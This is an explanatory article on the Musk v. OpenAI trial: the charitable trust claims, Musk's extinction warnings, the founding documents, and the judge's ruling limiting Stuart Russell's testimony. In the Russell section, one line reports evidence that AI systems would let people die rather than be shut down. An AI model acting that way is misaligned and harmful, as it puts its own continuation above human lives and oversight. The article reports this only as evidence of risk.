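# AI extinction warnings and the fight for control in the Musk v. OpenAI trial

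## What was Musk v. OpenAI about?

*Musk v. Altman*, better known as Musk v. OpenAI, was a lawsuit over whether the leaders of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had betrayed its origins as a charity. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, helped found OpenAI in 2015 and gave it tens of millions of dollars. He said he had done so because he feared what advanced AI could do to humanity, and he accused his former partners of turning the charity into a private fortune. OpenAI replied that Musk had wanted to run the organization himself, failed to get his way, and sued only after starting a competitor. A federal jury in Oakland, California, heard the case in April and May 2026 and found that Musk had filed too late, so the court never ruled on whether he was right.

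Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, though witnesses at the trial defined it differently. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. People in the courtroom usually called it "extinction".

Musk sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman, and Microsoft, which had put billions of dollars into OpenAI. Steven Molo led Musk's legal team at trial, alongside Marc Toberoff, who had filed the case. William Savitt represented OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, and Russell Cohen represented Microsoft. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers presided.

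### Timeline

Most of these dates up to the lawsuit come from the undisputed facts in the judge's ruling of 15 January 2026, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw), in which she refused to decide the main claims without a trial.

- December 2015: Musk, Altman, Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit.
- 2017: The founders discussed a for-profit arm to raise more money, and could not agree on terms.
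- 20 February 2018: Musk resigned from the board, though he kept paying for office space until September 2020.
- 11 March 2019: OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP.
- July 2019: Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in the subsidiary.
- March 2021: Microsoft invested another $2 billion.
- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- January 2023: Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion more.
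- 2023: Musk launched xAI, a for-profit AI company that makes the chatbot Grok and is now part of SpaceX.
- 29 February 2024: Musk sued in a California state court, in a case he later withdrew.
- 5 August 2024: Musk sued again in federal court, and added Microsoft as a defendant on 14 November.
- February 2025: OpenAI rejected Musk's $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets.
- October 2025: OpenAI completed the restructuring known as the recapitalization.
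- 27 April 2026: The lawyers and the judge picked a jury.
- 18 May 2026: The jury returned its verdict.

### OpenAI's corporate structure

A charity may own a business. Molo compared this to a museum's gift shop, which can make a profit as long as the profit supports the museum. OpenAI's nonprofit created a for-profit business in 2019 because the founders had concluded that building AGI would take far more money than donors would give.

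OpenAI LP capped investors' returns, and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit. An OpenAI representative testified before trial that the cap was "north of $250 billion". Microsoft had rights to up to $20 billion in profits on its first $1 billion, up to $12 billion on its next $2 billion and, on its 2023 investment of $10 billion, up to $60 billion, a ceiling that would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. OpenAI also moved all its employees, and "substantially all" of the intellectual property the nonprofit had developed, into the subsidiary. Altman had sent Musk a draft announcement of the new company, but Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that he told Musk the size of the cap or the extent of the transfer.

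The 2025 recapitalization turned the subsidiary into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, took a stake of about 26 percent, and Microsoft took about 27 percent. OpenAI valued itself at $852 billion at the end of March 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk testifies against OpenAI, seeking Sam Altman's ouster* (2026), so the Foundation's stake is worth more than $200 billion on paper.

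Both sides could use that number. Savitt told the jury that the nonprofit remained in control, and OpenAI's lawyers argued that their clients had built one of the best-funded charities in the world. Musk testified that he did not object to a business that funds a charity, but did object to one that takes "the vast majority of value" away from it.

### The claims that reached the jury

Musk's November 2024 complaint contained 26 claims. Gonzalez Rogers set the antitrust and unfair-competition claims aside for a later phase, along with OpenAI's counterclaims. In January 2026 she threw out two claims against Microsoft. The claim for interfering with a contract failed because Musk had already given up the contract claim it depended on. The unjust enrichment claim failed because he could not identify any benefit Microsoft had obtained directly from him.

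The judge let Musk's fraud claims go forward, but he dropped them three days before jury selection, saying he wanted to "streamline" the case. Mekelburg and Burnson (2026), in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*, reported that two claims remained, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. A third, against Microsoft, depended on the charitable trust claim. Without the fraud claims, the jurors would no longer have to decide whether Altman and Brockman had knowingly lied to Musk to keep his support.

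Breach of charitable trust means using assets given for a charitable purpose in a way that violates that purpose. Under California law, Musk had to show that he had intended to create a trust, that the trust held property, and that it had a charitable purpose. He then had to show that Altman, Brockman or the Foundation had breached it.

The difficulty was whether Musk had given for a specific purpose, since an ordinary gift to a charity does not create a trust. Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans* explains the judge's instructions on this in detail. She gave the example of a hospital, where money for research on a particular disease can create a trust but money for the hospital in general cannot. Musk said he had given specifically for the safe development of open-source AI (which outsiders can freely use and inspect) for the benefit of humanity and not for anyone's enrichment. OpenAI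 said he had given general support, and Savitt told the jury there was no record of any promise to stay a nonprofit forever or to open-source everything.

When OpenAI's lawyers questioned Musk under oath before the trial, he named two conditions on his gifts: that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a nonprofit. He did not name safety as a separate condition, though it was part of the purpose he described and a good part of his motive. So a jury could in principle have decided the trust claim without saying much about whether OpenAI's models were safe.

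It was also unclear whether a donor could bring this claim. California once allowed only its attorney general to enforce a charitable trust, but in 1964 the state's Supreme Court extended that right to people with a "special interest" in the trust. The attorney general declined to join Musk's case, and OpenAI argued that Musk had no such interest, partly because he had given through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds. These are accounts at firms such as Fidelity and Vanguard, which take ownership of the money and pass it on at the donor's suggestion. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed with OpenAI. She held that a donor who sets up a trust has an interest in seeing its terms kept, and that excluding donors who give through intermediaries would make a great many charitable trusts harder to enforce.

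Musk brought a claim of unjust enrichment against Altman, Brockman, the Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, which required him to prove that they had received a benefit at his expense and unjustly kept it. He argued that OpenAI's leaders had broken an unwritten agreement with him about what his money was for, and had kept the gains. Molo pointed the jury to Brockman's stake in the company, worth about $30 billion.

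Musk accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting a breach of charitable trust. Cohen said in his opening statement that the claim required a trust, a breach of it, Microsoft's knowledge of the breach, and its substantial participation, Local News Matters reported. Before trial, the parties disputed whether Microsoft had that knowledge. Suspicion is not enough in law, but a plaintiff may prove actual knowledge with circumstantial evidence. Gonzalez Rogers thought Musk had enough evidence to put before a jury, including an early 2018 email in which Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, responded to OpenAI's commercial ambitions by writing, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" Microsoft answered that it had investigated carefully before investing and had found no sign of any conditions on Musk's gifts.

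The statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim, was two years for unjust enrichment and three for the other two claims. Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* describes two further defences that the defendants raised. One was laches, an unreasonable delay that harms the other side. The other was unclean hands, the idea that a court should not help someone whose own conduct in the matter was seriously wrong.

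### What Musk asked for

Three weeks before the trial, in Musk (2026), *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, his lawyers set out five orders they would seek if he won:

- an injunction holding OpenAI to "safety-first AI development", open research and the broad benefit of humanity;
- the removal of Altman from the nonprofit's board, and of both Altman and Brockman as officers of the for-profit;
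- the return to the charity of the equity and other personal gains the two men had made from the for-profit;
- the return to the charity of all other improper gains, including Microsoft's;
- the reversal of the for-profit conversion and the 2025 recapitalization.

The first of these would have affected AI safety the most. Musk's lawyers wanted the court to supervise, under threat of contempt, future product releases that touched on the founding commitments, so a federal judge might have ended up reviewing whether OpenAI could release a new model.

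In the same filing, Musk pledged to seek no remedy that would benefit him personally, but in January he had asked for damages to be paid to him, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI called the April filing a "legal ambush".

Press reports give several figures for the damages. The $134 billion figure is the top of a range, starting at $79 billion, from Musk's expert witness, the financial economist C. Paul Wazzan. Wazzan started from a $500 billion valuation of OpenAI. iAfrica reported his estimate that OpenAI had wrongly gained between $65.5 billion and $109.4 billion, and Microsoft between $13.3 billion and $25.1 billion. He assumed the defendants were liable and attributed 50 to 75 percent of the nonprofit's value to Musk's early money and help. The high end is about 3,500 times what Musk gave in cash. Gonzalez Rogers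 was willing to let Wazzan present his method, but BTW Media pointed out that she never approved the amount. The $150 billion in some coverage of the verdict, including that of Michigan Public (2026) and Fortune (2026), is a looser upper figure for what the defendants might have had to give up.

Reported totals for his donations vary similarly. The best figure is about $38 million, which Gonzalez Rogers treated as undisputed and Musk gave in his testimony. It includes $12.7 million for office space, and most of the rest came in payments of $5 million a quarter. The $44 million figure comes from Musk's 2024 request for an injunction, and The Next Web still used it when the trial opened.

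OpenAI and Musk had previously given larger figures. According to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, OpenAI said at its launch that Musk had committed to giving as much as $1 billion over time, and Musk wrote on X in 2023 that he had donated $100 million. Ruwitch (2026) reported that when Savitt pressed him on the gap, Musk answered that his reputation and other help also had value and brought his contribution to more than $100 million.

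### The advisory jury

Musk sought orders to hand back gains, remove officers and undo a restructuring. Federal judges decide such requests themselves, but they may seat an advisory jury. Its findings guide the judge but aren't binding, unlike a jury's verdict in most civil trials over money. *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury* (Berg, 2026) reports that all the parties accepted an advisory jury on 16 April. They also agreed to split the trial in two, with the jury advising on liability and Gonzalez Rogers then deciding any remedies alone.

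Choosing nine jurors without fixed views took about five hours. Many of the 40 candidates had a low opinion of Musk, Altman or both, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed one who said he could not put aside his feelings about Musk. Bloomberg's *Musk v. Altman Jurors 'Rose Up to the Plate,' Judge Seats Nine* (2026) quotes her as saying of Musk, "The reality is that people don't like him." She added that many did not like Altman either.

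Advisory juries are rare. The law professor Shari Diamond said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that their verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court. The judge makes the binding decision, and Gonzalez Rogers accepted the jury's finding as soon as she heard it.

### The two stories

Musk claimed that he had funded a charity to keep a dangerous technology in safe hands, and that Altman and Brockman, with Microsoft's help, had taken the charity for themselves. OpenAI argued that Musk had tried to take control, left when the others refused, and objected only after OpenAI began succeeding without him. The jury did not decide between these accounts. MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026) reported that jurors needed to answer only two of the verdict form's eight questions, both about whether Musk had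 sued in time.

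## How did Musk link extinction to a broken promise?

Musk's lawyers had to connect the fear that AI might kill everyone to a complaint about what a charity had done with its money. Steven Molo began in his opening statement on the morning of 28 April, and Musk continued as the first witness that afternoon and the next day. Both said that the danger of AI was the reason for founding a charity, and that a charity was safer than a company because nobody stood to get rich from it.

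### Molo's opening statement

Molo quoted OpenAI's founding aim of benefiting humanity without having to make money, and told the jurors that the defendants "stole a charity". He said Musk had worried since college about what would happen when computers became smarter than people, and had grown more worried as AI improved and the government did little about it. NPR's John Ruwitch reported that Molo promised expert testimony on dangers such as AI manipulating financial markets, AI spreading misinformation, and a "concentration risk" if one company or a few people controlled a superpowerful system. These harms are serious but far less severe than extinction, a subject on which the judge set limits.

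Molo then turned his gift-shop comparison into an accusation, saying the shop may not "loot the museum and sell the Picassos", Local News Matters reported. In The Ringer's version, the paintings are then locked away where nobody can see them. The Picassos stand for OpenAI's technology, so the comparison covers two complaints, that the value left the charity and that the research became secret. It also helped Musk explain why he had waited to sue. Molo said the 2019 subsidiary had looked like an ordinary gift shop, and that Musk understood what had happened only in late 2022, when word spread that Microsoft would invest another $10 billion.

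Molo asked the jurors to write down three questions and put them to themselves every day of the trial:

- Did OpenAI have a charitable mission to operate as a nonprofit and develop safe, open-source AI for the good of humanity?
- Did Altman and Brockman violate that mission through what they did with the for-profit business?
- Did Microsoft know about the mission, and substantially help them to breach it?

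Molo presented safety as part of OpenAI's mission, along with the nonprofit form and open source, and did not ask how dangerous AI really is. He also made the jurors' task sound easier than it was. OpenAI plainly had a charitable mission of some kind, but that alone did not mean Musk's gifts had created a trust.

### Musk's testimony on the dangers of AI

Musk's headline-making warning that AI "could also kill us all" came after he said it could cure diseases and make everyone prosperous, according to Courthouse News' *Musk takes the stand in AI war against Altman*. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, quoted him as wanting "a Gene Roddenberry outcome", a reference to the creator of *Star Trek*, rather than a *Terminator* one. Musk also called AI a "double-edged sword" and described his brain-implant company, Neuralink, as a safety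 project that would bring about "AI-human symbiosis".

Musk thought the danger was near. When Molo asked him to describe AGI, he said it was the point at which AI becomes "as smart as any human". He said "we are getting close to that point" and that AI would be smarter than any human as soon as next year (2027). Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) observed in *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* that he said this despite the judge's instructions to stay off the wider dangers of AI. Musk was testifying as a party, not as an expert, so his forecast was better evidence of what he believed than of what AI would do.

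Musk traced OpenAI's origin to an argument with Google co-founder Larry Page at Page's home. Musk said he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived. When Musk called that insane, Page called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who puts humans ahead of digital beings. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'," Musk told the court. Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026) also quotes his conclusion: "What would be the opposite of Google? An open-source nonprofit." He said Google had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent" at the time, with nothing to balance it. He also said Page never spoke to him again after he recruited Ilya Sutskever from Google.

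This is Musk's account of a private conversation, and it conveniently fits his explanation of why he founded a charity. But there is separate evidence for his worry about Google. Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015 that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. In her January ruling, Gonzalez Rogers treated this as the founders' shared conclusion.

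The jurors may not have followed all of Musk's story. Katie Baker, who covered the day for The Ringer, found his telling so muddled that she doubted she would have understood it without already knowing the story.

### The meeting with President Obama

Musk also testified that he met President Barack Obama one-on-one in 2015 and warned him about AI. According to Kastle FM, he "spent an hour" on the subject and asked for no favours for his companies. Molo had told the jury that Musk urged Obama to regulate the technology. Musk said he talked about AI to everyone he knew then, until his brother asked him to stop bringing it up at parties because it was "a buzzkill".

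William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, questioned the Obama story in cross-examination by asking whether anyone except Musk had ever said the meeting was about AI safety. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, Savitt was challenging Musk's picture of himself as "the paladin of safety and regulation", and he implied over hours of questions that Musk's safety concerns grew stronger whenever somebody else was in charge.

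It was a good question, because few people can confirm what happened in a private meeting. But it was more relevant to Musk's credibility than to his claim. Even if he misremembered or embellished the meeting, the founders' emails show that they were discussing safety that same year.

### The argument in steps

Neither Musk nor Molo set the case out as a chain of reasoning, but it comes down to six claims:

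1. Advanced AI could kill everyone.
2. A developer that needs to make a profit is more likely to let that happen.
3. The founders therefore set OpenAI up as an open nonprofit.
4. Musk gave his money on the condition that it stay one.
5. That condition created a charitable trust.
6. Altman, Brockman and OpenAI broke the trust, with Microsoft's help.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. The founding documents support the third quite well. The second and fourth depend largely on Musk's word. The last two are legal conclusions, and the founders wrote nothing about them.

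### Did the claim need extinction to be likely?

OpenAI's lawyers hardly disputed that advanced AI could be dangerous. Axios noted that Savitt did not challenge Musk's fears about AGI and argued instead that Musk was at least as interested in profiting from it as anyone at OpenAI.

Savitt would have had trouble arguing otherwise, because his own client had said much the same as Musk. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May 2023, he and Sutskever signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

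It is unclear whether the jurors saw either text. Reuters, Axios, Courthouse News, and Ortutay and O'Brien mention neither in their reports on Musk's testimony. The jurors did see some of Altman's early emails to Musk. Courthouse News describes one in which Altman proposed a leadership group of himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar of eBay and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Those names come from an email of 24 June 2015, in which Altman also wrote that "safety should be a first-class requirement". Musk replied, "Agree on all". So the jury probably saw Altman's statement on safety, though it is far milder than his blog post.

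For safety to count in his favour, Musk needed to show only that developing AI safely was part of the purpose of his gift, and that the defendants then used the gift in a way that violated that purpose. He did not have to prove that extinction was likely, or even possible. Under the broad legal standard in Gonzalez Rogers's January ruling, which FindLaw reproduces, a purpose is charitable if achieving it would benefit the community enough, and promoting research or education qualifies. A donor who pays for research into a rare disease, for example, does not have to show that an epidemic is coming.

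A juror could therefore have found for Musk while thinking killer AI was science fiction, or expected it within the decade and still found against him after concluding that he had attached no conditions to his money. Musk could have left safety out of his case, since the two conditions he had named under oath before the trial were open source and nonprofit status.

Jurors might well wonder why Musk, one of the world's best-known businessmen, would put $38 million into a laboratory and take no shares in it. His talk of extinction provides a plausible motive, fear of what AI might do, and makes the gift look more like one with a purpose attached. "I deliberately chose this," he said of the nonprofit form, "for the public good."

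### Does a profit motive make AI more dangerous?

The fear of extinction is a reason to object to OpenAI's corporate structure only if profit makes AI more dangerous. Musk held the strongest version of the view that it does. According to Axios, he told Molo that humanity could stop AI from "killing us all" only by keeping profit-seekers away from it. He said the people building AGI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns".

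The founders had made a similar but weaker claim in the launch statement. They said that because their research was "free from financial obligations", they could "better focus on a positive human impact". They were claiming that a nonprofit would find it easier to do good, which does not imply that a company cannot be safe.

Savitt tested the strong version by asking Musk what he knew about OpenAI's safety protocols. Musk answered that OpenAI could not be safe because it sought a profit. Savitt then asked about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety test results. "Safety card? Why would it be a card?" Musk replied. His own company, xAI, calls its equivalent a model card. The exchange suggested that Musk had inferred from OpenAI's structure that it must be unsafe, without looking very hard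 at what it did.

Musk's other testimony made it harder to defend the claim that any profit motive makes AI unsafe. He acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company and said that such companies "can be socially beneficial". He also said he had favoured a for-profit arm for OpenAI so long as it was "a small adjunct to the nonprofit", but under that claim even a small arm would be unsafe.

Musk would have done better with the more modest argument that investors who expect large returns give a company reasons to release its models early and keep its research secret. Those reasons get stronger as the sums grow, which fits the gift-shop comparison, in which the trouble starts when the shop outgrows the museum. But this is a claim about degree, so it would need evidence of how OpenAI behaved before and after it took investors' money, which Musk's belief that a profit-seeking company cannot be safe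 did not provide.

### What the founders wrote down

Musk's claim that the founders had meant OpenAI to be an open nonprofit was better supported. Besides Altman's emails, three texts are important. The first is OpenAI's *Certificate of Incorporation of a Non-Stock Corporation*, which the Delaware authorities received on 8 December 2015. The second is the launch statement, which came out three days later. The third is an email about how open OpenAI should be, which Sutskever sent to Musk and the other founders on 2 January 2016 and OpenAI published in 2024.

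| Document | On profit | On openness | On safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's email to Musk, June 2015 | Technology "owned by the foundation" | Use it for "the good of the world" | "Safety should be a first-class requirement" |
| Certificate of incorporation, December 2015 | Not "organized for the private gain of any person" | Will "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable" | Nothing in the purpose clause |
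| Launch statement, December 2015 | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | Researchers "strongly encouraged to publish their work" | AI should spread as widely "as is possible safely" |
| Sutskever's email, January 2016 | Nothing | OpenAI should become less open as it gets closer to building AI | Sharing everything could help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe AI |

OpenAI's nonprofit form is clear throughout 2015. In its founding certificate, as quoted by the fact-checking site Lenz, the founders made it a nonprofit "exclusively for charitable and/or educational purposes". Reuters pointed out that the launch statement does not include the word "charity", which Musk used repeatedly on the stand, but this matters little given the certificate's wording.

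The record contains less about safety. In its motion to end the case without a trial, OpenAI (2025) quoted the certificate the founders registered with the state, in which they gave the "specific purpose" as funding "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". They added that the technology would benefit the public, but not that it had to be safe. They mentioned safety in their private emails and in a single word of their public statement.

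The word "safely" has since disappeared from OpenAI's launch statement. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the statement on the day it came out for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from AI. In that version, the founders wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same wording a day later. The post on OpenAI's website, still dated 11 December 2015, now reads "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" (OpenAI, 2015). It is unclear when or why the wording changed. The post still includes the founders' warning about how much AI could "damage society if built or used incorrectly".

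The documents weaken Musk's case most on openness. He presented open source and safety as parts of one promise, but the founders saw early on that the two could conflict. The phrase "when applicable" in the certificate and the word "safely" in the launch statement both left them room to hold things back. On an early mission page, OpenAI promised not to keep information private "for private benefit", but expected to set up "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns".

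Sutskever told Musk more bluntly that the "open" in OpenAI meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science, to which Musk answered, "Yup."

That one-word reply is hard to reconcile with an unqualified condition that OpenAI publish its technology, but it does not show that Musk agreed to everything OpenAI did later. Sutskever was talking about secrecy for safety, while Musk complained about secrecy for Microsoft's profits. OpenAI later dropped the open-source commitment from its certificate. The original said the company would "seek to open source" its technology, but since April 2020 the text has said it will "seek to distribute" the technology for the public benefit.

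PBS reported that Savitt also questioned Musk about emails from before OpenAI's founding in which Musk discussed whether an ordinary for-profit company would be better than a nonprofit. In one, from November 2015, Musk suggested a standard corporation with a nonprofit running in parallel. Musk testified that he could have started OpenAI as a business and specifically chose not to. The emails are consistent with that testimony, since people who make a choice have usually considered the alternative, but they show that he did not think from the beginning that a nonprofit was the only safe form.

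### Did Musk attach conditions to his money?

Molo asked Musk whether he would have given OpenAI his money, time and energy if its mission had not been to develop the technology as a nonprofit for humanity's benefit. Musk said no. That was his most direct evidence that he gave because of the mission. But donors have many reasons for giving that never become terms of the gift, and his answer does not show that he told anyone at the time that his gifts came with conditions.

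The paperwork favours OpenAI. Its lawyers pointed out that the company's tax filings and audited accounts reported no donations with restrictions of this kind. Microsoft added that OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption mentioned no agreements with Musk. His contracts with the intermediaries that passed on the money described his contributions as "unconditional and irrevocable", although Gonzalez Rogers had ruled that this wording did not stop him from suing.

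The nearest thing to a written condition is an email Musk sent during the founders' talks in September 2017. He refused to keep funding OpenAI without "a firm commitment to stay" a nonprofit, and said he would otherwise be providing "free funding for you to create a startup". Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. But Musk had already given most of his money, and the email could not add a condition to those gifts, though it could be evidence of what he had understood all along. After he left the board, he paid a little under $10 million more, all of it for office space.

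The evidence better supported Musk's account of how he felt at the end. On 29 April he testified that by late 2022 he feared Altman was trying to "steal the charity", adding, "It turned out to be true," according to AP's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (2026). Jurors saw a text message in which Musk called Microsoft's planned $10 billion investment a "bait and switch". Altman replied, "I agree this feels bad," and offered him the chance to buy stock, which Musk said "felt like a bribe". In that reply, Altman seems to admit that Musk had some reason to be upset, but he does not admit that Musk had set terms in 2016.

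### Was there a trust, and did anyone break it?

Even if the jury believed Musk about why he gave, OpenAI could still argue that his donations were general support for the organization. Its whole purpose was to develop AI for the public, so a gift for that purpose supported everything it did. OpenAI had received about $133 million in donations between 2016 and 2020, and if agreeing with the mission were enough to create a trust, many other donors would have had one too.

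Gonzalez Rogers rejected the strict form of this argument in January. She held that a donor does not have to add special conditions when the gift already matches what the charity does. In her example, money given to a research hospital "to support medical research" can create a trust even though research is already the hospital's purpose. Musk's lawyers went further, arguing that the rule about general gifts applied to ordinary donors but not to founders. The judge called that "novel, and unsupported" and said she did not need to address it.

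The hospital example in the judge's jury instructions, which Local News Matters reported, was narrower because the gift was for research on one disease. That may have hurt Musk. AI research in general was all that OpenAI did, so he needed the words "safe" and "open-source" to narrow the purpose enough to fit the example. This was the only part of the legal claim where safety could have helped him, but the founders had left it out of the certificate.

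When the judge refused in March 2025 to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial, she wrote that whether a trust existed "remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She found the founders' emails "highly suggestive", but not enough for an injunction.

Musk said the defendants broke the alleged trust with the 2023 Microsoft deal, which gave Microsoft valuable rights to OpenAI's technology and a larger share of its profits. His side also pointed to the equity that insiders received, including Brockman's $30 billion and about $7 billion for Sutskever, and to deals between OpenAI and companies in which Altman and Brockman had invested heavily. These complaints all concern who got the money and who could use the technology.

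OpenAI also appealed to the mission in response. Savitt told the jury that investors' money had been essential to it, and that Musk's early donations had been only "enough to keep the lights on".

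## Why did the judge bar talk of extinction?

Musk's lawyers wanted someone other than Musk to tell the jury that AI was dangerous, so they hired Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. Gonzalez Rogers let him describe many of the risks of AI, but not extinction. She wrote in her order that Russell had cited other people's estimates of the chance of extinction and could not vouch for them. During the trial she added a broader reason, that the case was about a charity and not about whether AI is safe.

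### OpenAI's objections to Russell

Russell has studied AI for nearly fifty years and co-wrote its standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. He has warned for years that AI could end in disaster. In March 2023, he and Musk both signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI research.

The parties filed briefs about AI safety and other disputed evidence on 25 February 2026, according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*. OpenAI wanted to exclude Russell altogether. Its lawyers called him a "prominent AI doomer" who had "made a career giving public lectures warning that AI might kill off humanity", in a motion quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. They described his views as "dystopian", "speculative" and "alarmist".

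This was awkward for OpenAI, because Altman and Russell had both signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. The Midas Project, a civil society group that had criticized OpenAI's restructuring, pointed this out. It also noted that OpenAI's lawyers dismissed worries about an AI race as irrelevant, although OpenAI had warned of such a race in its charter. The group was right about the signatures, though it was hardly neutral, since OpenAI had earlier served it with a sweeping subpoena in the Musk case.

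The name-calling in OpenAI's motion was hard to reconcile with what Altman had said in public. But the part that succeeded, the objection to Russell's method, did not conflict with his statements, because someone can believe that AI might kill everyone and also think that nobody knows how to calculate the odds.

### The two legal tests

OpenAI relied on two of the Federal Rules of Evidence, and a judge can exclude testimony under either.

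Under Rule 702, the judge decides whether jurors may hear an expert's opinion. Ordinary witnesses mostly describe what they saw and heard, while experts may give opinions, which jurors often cannot check for themselves. So the judge first decides whether the expert is qualified and whether the opinion is relevant and reliable. Lawyers call an objection on these grounds a *Daubert* challenge, after a 1993 Supreme Court case. The judge does not have to agree with an opinion to find it reliable, but can exclude even a distinguished scientist's estimate if no method supports it.

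Under Rule 403, a judge may keep out any relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. All good evidence hurts somebody's case, so prejudice is "unfair" only when it tempts jurors to decide for a bad reason, such as fear or disgust. A gruesome photograph of a victim is a typical example when nobody disputes how the victim died. Because the danger must "substantially" outweigh the value, the jury gets to see the evidence when the two are close.

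### Where did the 1 to 3 percent come from?

Gonzalez Rogers heard both sides on 13 March. OpenAI's lawyer accepted Russell's academic credentials but said his opinions were only personal views with too little scientific support. Local News Matters reported that the judge made no final ruling but expected to let Russell testify.

The lawyer then asked the judge, if she let Russell testify, to at least stop him from telling jurors that AGI might threaten humanity's existence. The lawyer said Russell had put the risk at 1 to 3 percent a year over ten years, with no scientific basis, and that jurors who heard this might start worrying about themselves and their families. Musk's lawyers replied that they were not putting a number on the risk, and that Russell had cited estimates from industry leaders only to support his view that the risk existed. The judge said she would look at the question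 again.

The lawyer was describing an annual extinction risk of 1 to 3 percent, which compounds to roughly 10 to 26 percent over the decade. If the risk is 1 percent every year, and surviving one year doesn't change the risk in the next, humanity's chance of surviving all ten years is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90.4 percent. That leaves a 9.6 percent chance of extinction. At 3 percent a year, the chance of survival falls to about 73.7 percent and the chance of extinction rises to 26.3 percent. It is easy to see why the lawyer did not want a jury to hear about a risk that large.

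But the figure may not have been Russell's own estimate. It comes from an opposing lawyer's description of his report, and Musk's side told the judge at the same hearing that Russell had cited extinction probabilities without adopting them as his own opinion.

Russell's sworn pretrial testimony on 2 December 2025 helps explain the confusion. In the passages quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he could not say where the widely quoted estimates came from. He cited the economist Daron Acemoglu's figure of a 25 percent risk, which he took to be a best guess, and said that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several AI companies gave numbers in the same range. A risk of 10 to 30 percent spread evenly over ten years is 1 to 3 percent a year, so Russell may have converted other people's guesses into an annual rate. This possible explanation would fit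 both the lawyer's description and what Musk's side said.

Russell had good reason to want an annual rate, because he was arguing that the risk from AI should be no higher than the background risk from hazards such as asteroids. He thought people would accept something closer to 1 in 100 million a year, and a risk of 1 percent a year is a million times higher. Even if the experts' estimates were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be far above his limit. But his argument depends on their guesses having some value as evidence, and Russell could not show that they did.

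When the questioner asked whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk, Russell called it "the right question". Asked again, he said it was "very difficult partly because we don't understand how these systems work". He said the evidence so far was qualitative, such as signs that AI systems would let people die rather than be switched off. His honest answers were very useful to OpenAI's lawyers.

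### The written ruling

On 25 March, Gonzalez Rogers allowed three of the four opinions in which Russell had summarized his evidence (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Pretrial Order No. 2*, 2026).

| Russell's opinion | Ruling |
|---|---|
| AI is a powerful technology that will transform society | Allowed |
| Without more work on understanding and controlling AI, it poses substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and wider harm to society | Allowed |
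| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the risks | Allowed |
| If nobody adequately addresses the risks, they could become "potentially catastrophic" | Excluded |

In March, the judge had no doubt that Russell was qualified. She also rejected OpenAI's argument that his opinions were irrelevant because he had not examined the company's safety practices. She wrote that his views on the power and risks of AI were "directly related to Musk's theory of the case" and could help jurors decide whether OpenAI had breached its charitable commitments by pursuing profit.

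OpenAI had also complained that Russell based his opinion about incentives only on his own "say-so" and an anonymous news article. The judge answered that Russell's long experience in the field and his work on AI safety policy were a sufficient basis, and that Russell had also cited the huge private investments in AI.

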